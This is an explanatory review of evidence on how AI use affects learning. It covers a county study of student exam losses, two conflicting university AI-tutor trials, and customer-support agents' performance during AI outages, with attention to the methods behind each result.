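The most alarming figures are losses of 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university one. They apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, although Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, gives them as the fall in overall student performance by June 2025. Among all students who had started using AI, the average loss was 7% on each exam. About 78% of the students who took these exams had used AI, so the average loss across all exam takers was about 5.5%.

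#### What else could explain the losses

The AI users' scores had moved in step with other students' before they started using AI, and the two groups' averages differed by only 0.2%. That supports the assumption of parallel trends up to the month when a student started, but something else could have happened in that month. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere. Their child might turn to a chatbot for help and also do worse at school, and researchers would mistake the effect of the parents' absence for an effect of AI.

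Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in the sample lost more than 20% within six months without using AI, so such events can't explain an average loss of that size. Demombynes agrees that they probably played a very minor part. This is strong evidence against explanations unrelated to AI, but weaker evidence against a gradual loss of interest in school. Students who have lost interest have good reason to get a chatbot to do their homework, and using it then makes it easier to lose more interest.

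The drop in study time also seems too small to explain the drop in scores. Students spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, or 5–6% of their total learning time, while their scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that an hour of solving problems teaches more than an average hour of study, and that students who hand their weekend homework to AI probably do the same with other work. Both explanations are plausible, but the data include only the main homework assignments.

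The dates when students started using AI are the weakest part of the data, because students had to remember them. *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists self-reported AI use among its limitations, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the lack of information about exam quality. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered with each tool, but nobody checked whether they did. However, scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had given dates that were too late.

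Start dates that are too early are harder to rule out. One group reported starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one of the students' most popular tools, Doubao, launched only in August 2023. The estimated loss after five months of use was largest in early 2023, at about 25%, and had shrunk to 16% by June 2025. This is odd, because AI was hardest to get and least able to do homework in the earlier period. Some students may have used earlier text generators, but others may have misremembered when they started, in which case something other than AI lowered their scores. The 24% and 18% losses on the entrance exams deserve the most caution because they depend on students who reported starting by June 2023.

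The questions about exam quality are easier to answer. Teachers write and mark the monthly exams themselves, but the loss was 23% on exams that were identical across the county. Outside experts write the entrance exams, and two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is.

The evidence that homework scores rose while exam scores fell is strong, since nearly every student's drop came after the reported start of AI use and heavier users' scores dropped more. The size of the drop is much less certain. The study covers one county, and its students mostly used general chatbots without supervision.

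### Two university trials with opposite results

Two university trials randomly assigned classes to get the AI, which avoided the problem of students choosing when to start. At the University of Maryland, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with an AI tutor than without one, in courses where only some sections had the tutor. In the trial across 19 universities, exam scores were 0.32 SD higher with the AI.

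#### How each trial made its comparison

The Maryland trial covered 2,379 students in the autumn of 2025. According to Barshay, the provost asked for a study before the university decided whether to offer the tutor to all 40,000 of its students. Liu and colleagues grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add the tutor. This random assignment takes the place of a test beforehand. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of adding one more AI tool.

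With only 30 instructors, chance differences can be large. If differences between instructors account for a tenth of the variation in grades, the formula for clustered samples implies that the 2,379 students provide about as much precision as 270 independently sampled students. Comparing similar courses recovers some of the lost precision. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the loss was 0.29 SD and not significant at the 5% level.

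In the 19-university trial, Li and colleagues combined random assignment with difference-in-differences. They collected exam scores from earlier terms of each class, when nobody had the new tools. Suppose that classes with AI averaged 74 in earlier terms and 78 in the first term with AI, while classes still waiting for theirs went from 70 to 71:

(78 − 74) − (71 − 70) = 3 points

If the SD of the scores is 10, the 3-point effect is 0.3 SD. Comparing only the latest scores would give 7 points, 4 of which would come from the AI classes' earlier lead.

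The "before" results come from different students in earlier terms, so they show how a class usually does and can't serve as a baseline test of the students in the study. The calculation assumes that the new students are about as able as the old ones and that the exams are about as hard. Because groups were assigned at random, any changes are likely to balance out between them. But instructors knew which group they were in and most set their own exams, so an instructor who had spent weeks building a practice tool might unintentionally have set questions close to what students practised with it.

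Li and colleagues excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments changed meaningfully during the trial. They also left classes that allowed AI in exams out of the analysis of learning. They had planned the first exclusion in advance, but it could still remove more classes from one group than from the other, because an instructor who redesigns a course around AI is more likely to change its exams. The main analysis of learning used 44 class-terms (one class in one term), along with earlier terms for comparison. When this analysis counted each class once instead of each student, the gain was 0.26 SD (95% interval 0.02 to 0.51).

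#### Why the results differ

The outcome measure probably explains part of the gap. The 19-university trial used exam scores, mostly from supervised paper exams. A course grade can include homework, quizzes and discussion posts, and recorded participation in these activities fell sharply in the Maryland classes with the tutor. If they make up 20% of a grade and students complete a tenth fewer of them, grades fall by about 2 points even if exam scores stay the same. If the SD of the grades is 8 points, that is a loss of 0.25 SD. Results from the final exams alone would show how much of the Maryland loss comes from lost coursework credit.

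But the trials also differed in whether participation fell. In Maryland, students with the tutor also viewed the course pages less (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Those who used it were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions. Li and colleagues found no significant change in engagement (−0.07 SD, interval −0.35 to 0.20), though they measured it as attendance in some classes and time online in others.

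The tools also differed. Maryland used a single assistant based on GPT-4o that answered from course materials. Instructors chose the materials and whether the assistant taught directly or acted as a tutor. About 74% of students' requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% asked for practice or test preparation, and under 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. In the 19-university trial, instructors built their own tools with technical help, including simulations, role-play with AI characters and coaches that asked questions. Most of these tools required students to attempt a problem before they saw the answer. Of the students who said what they valued most, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation.

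Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design tools for their own classes. But Maryland's instructors also had some control over their tool, so the two groups differed at most in how much freedom they had. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to show which designs worked.

Both trials assigned access at random, so assignment is unlikely to explain their opposite results. The trials did differ in the kind of instructor who took part. Instructors who agree to design an AI tool for their own course are probably keen on the idea, so the 19-university result may not apply to colleagues who would do it reluctantly. The courses also differed, since the 19-university trial covered applied science, technology and mathematics while Maryland's ranged from English to biology.

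Neither result is precise, so chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of a difference of more than half an SD. The most likely explanation is that Maryland's tutor mostly replaced things students were already doing for the course, while the instructor-built tools mostly added practice. Nobody has tested this directly, but a trial could give some instructors Maryland's assistant, help others build their own, and give both groups' students the same supervised exam.

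### Customer-service agents when the AI went down

An employer can rarely take an AI away from staff just to see what they have learned, but software sometimes fails. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used such failures to study more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The agents answered customers' technical questions by chat, while an AI read each chat and suggested replies they could use, change or ignore. The company gave agents the AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes as Strömberg and colleagues did.

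With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, which is a gain in assisted performance. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

During an outage, the agents had to work without the AI's suggestions. An outage is a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances almost as if researchers had changed them at random. The same agents' chats from before they had the AI serve as the "before" test, and their chats during outages serve as the test without AI.

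Some invented chat times show how to separate the effects:

| Average minutes per chat | Before the AI | Later, with the AI working | Later, during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the AI | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| Agents who don't have it yet | 40 | 39 | 39 |

During an outage, agents who normally use the AI are 4 minutes faster than they were before they had it. Agents without the AI became 1 minute faster from experience, so using the AI seems to have taught its users enough to save 3 minutes. Having the suggestions on screen saves another 3 minutes (36 − 33), which is the availability effect.

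Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents kept part of the productivity they had gained with the AI, even during outages. The retained gain was larger for agents who had used the AI longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If following suggestions stopped people from learning, we would expect the opposite.

The kind of help may explain it. The company had trained the AI on past chats, so its suggestions passed on the habits of the best agents, and less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. An agent who sends a good suggested reply has seen an example of one, like the people who read a rewritten cover letter in the experiment by Lira and colleagues. The agent will probably face the same problem again within days.

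Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the difference between those who followed them and those who didn't could have another cause. For example, people who take advice from an AI may also be more willing to take it from a manager.

An outage has advantages over a planned test. Agents don't know it is coming, so they can't prepare for it. They are also doing their normal jobs for their normal pay, so there is much less reason to doubt their effort than in online experiments that pay a flat fee. An outage also avoids the problem METR had with programmers who would not take part without AI.

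Several things that a researcher would control in a planned test are left to luck in an outage:

- **The problems.** A test gives both groups equally hard questions. Customers who write during an outage may have easier or harder problems than usual, particularly if outages happen at busy times.
- **Other tools.** If the fault also slows down the company's other software, chats will take longer for reasons unrelated to skill. If agents can still search the company's help pages, they are not working entirely alone.
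- **Timing.** An outage might last minutes or hours, and agents had the AI's suggestions in front of them just before it began. They may repeat a phrase they saw that morning. An outage can't show what they would remember after a month without the AI.
- **Choice.** An agent who expects the AI to return soon may leave a difficult customer waiting, so the finished chats would be the easier ones.

Researchers can check some of this by comparing the problems customers raised during outages with those raised in the hours before and after, and by looking at agents who were already working without AI when the outage began. If those agents also slowed down, the cause was something other than the missing suggestions.

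The outage data also cover only part of the job. Faster chats may mean that agents had learned the answers or had learned to end conversations sooner. To find out which, a company could switch off the suggestions for a random selection of chats every week and check whether those customers came back with the same problem.
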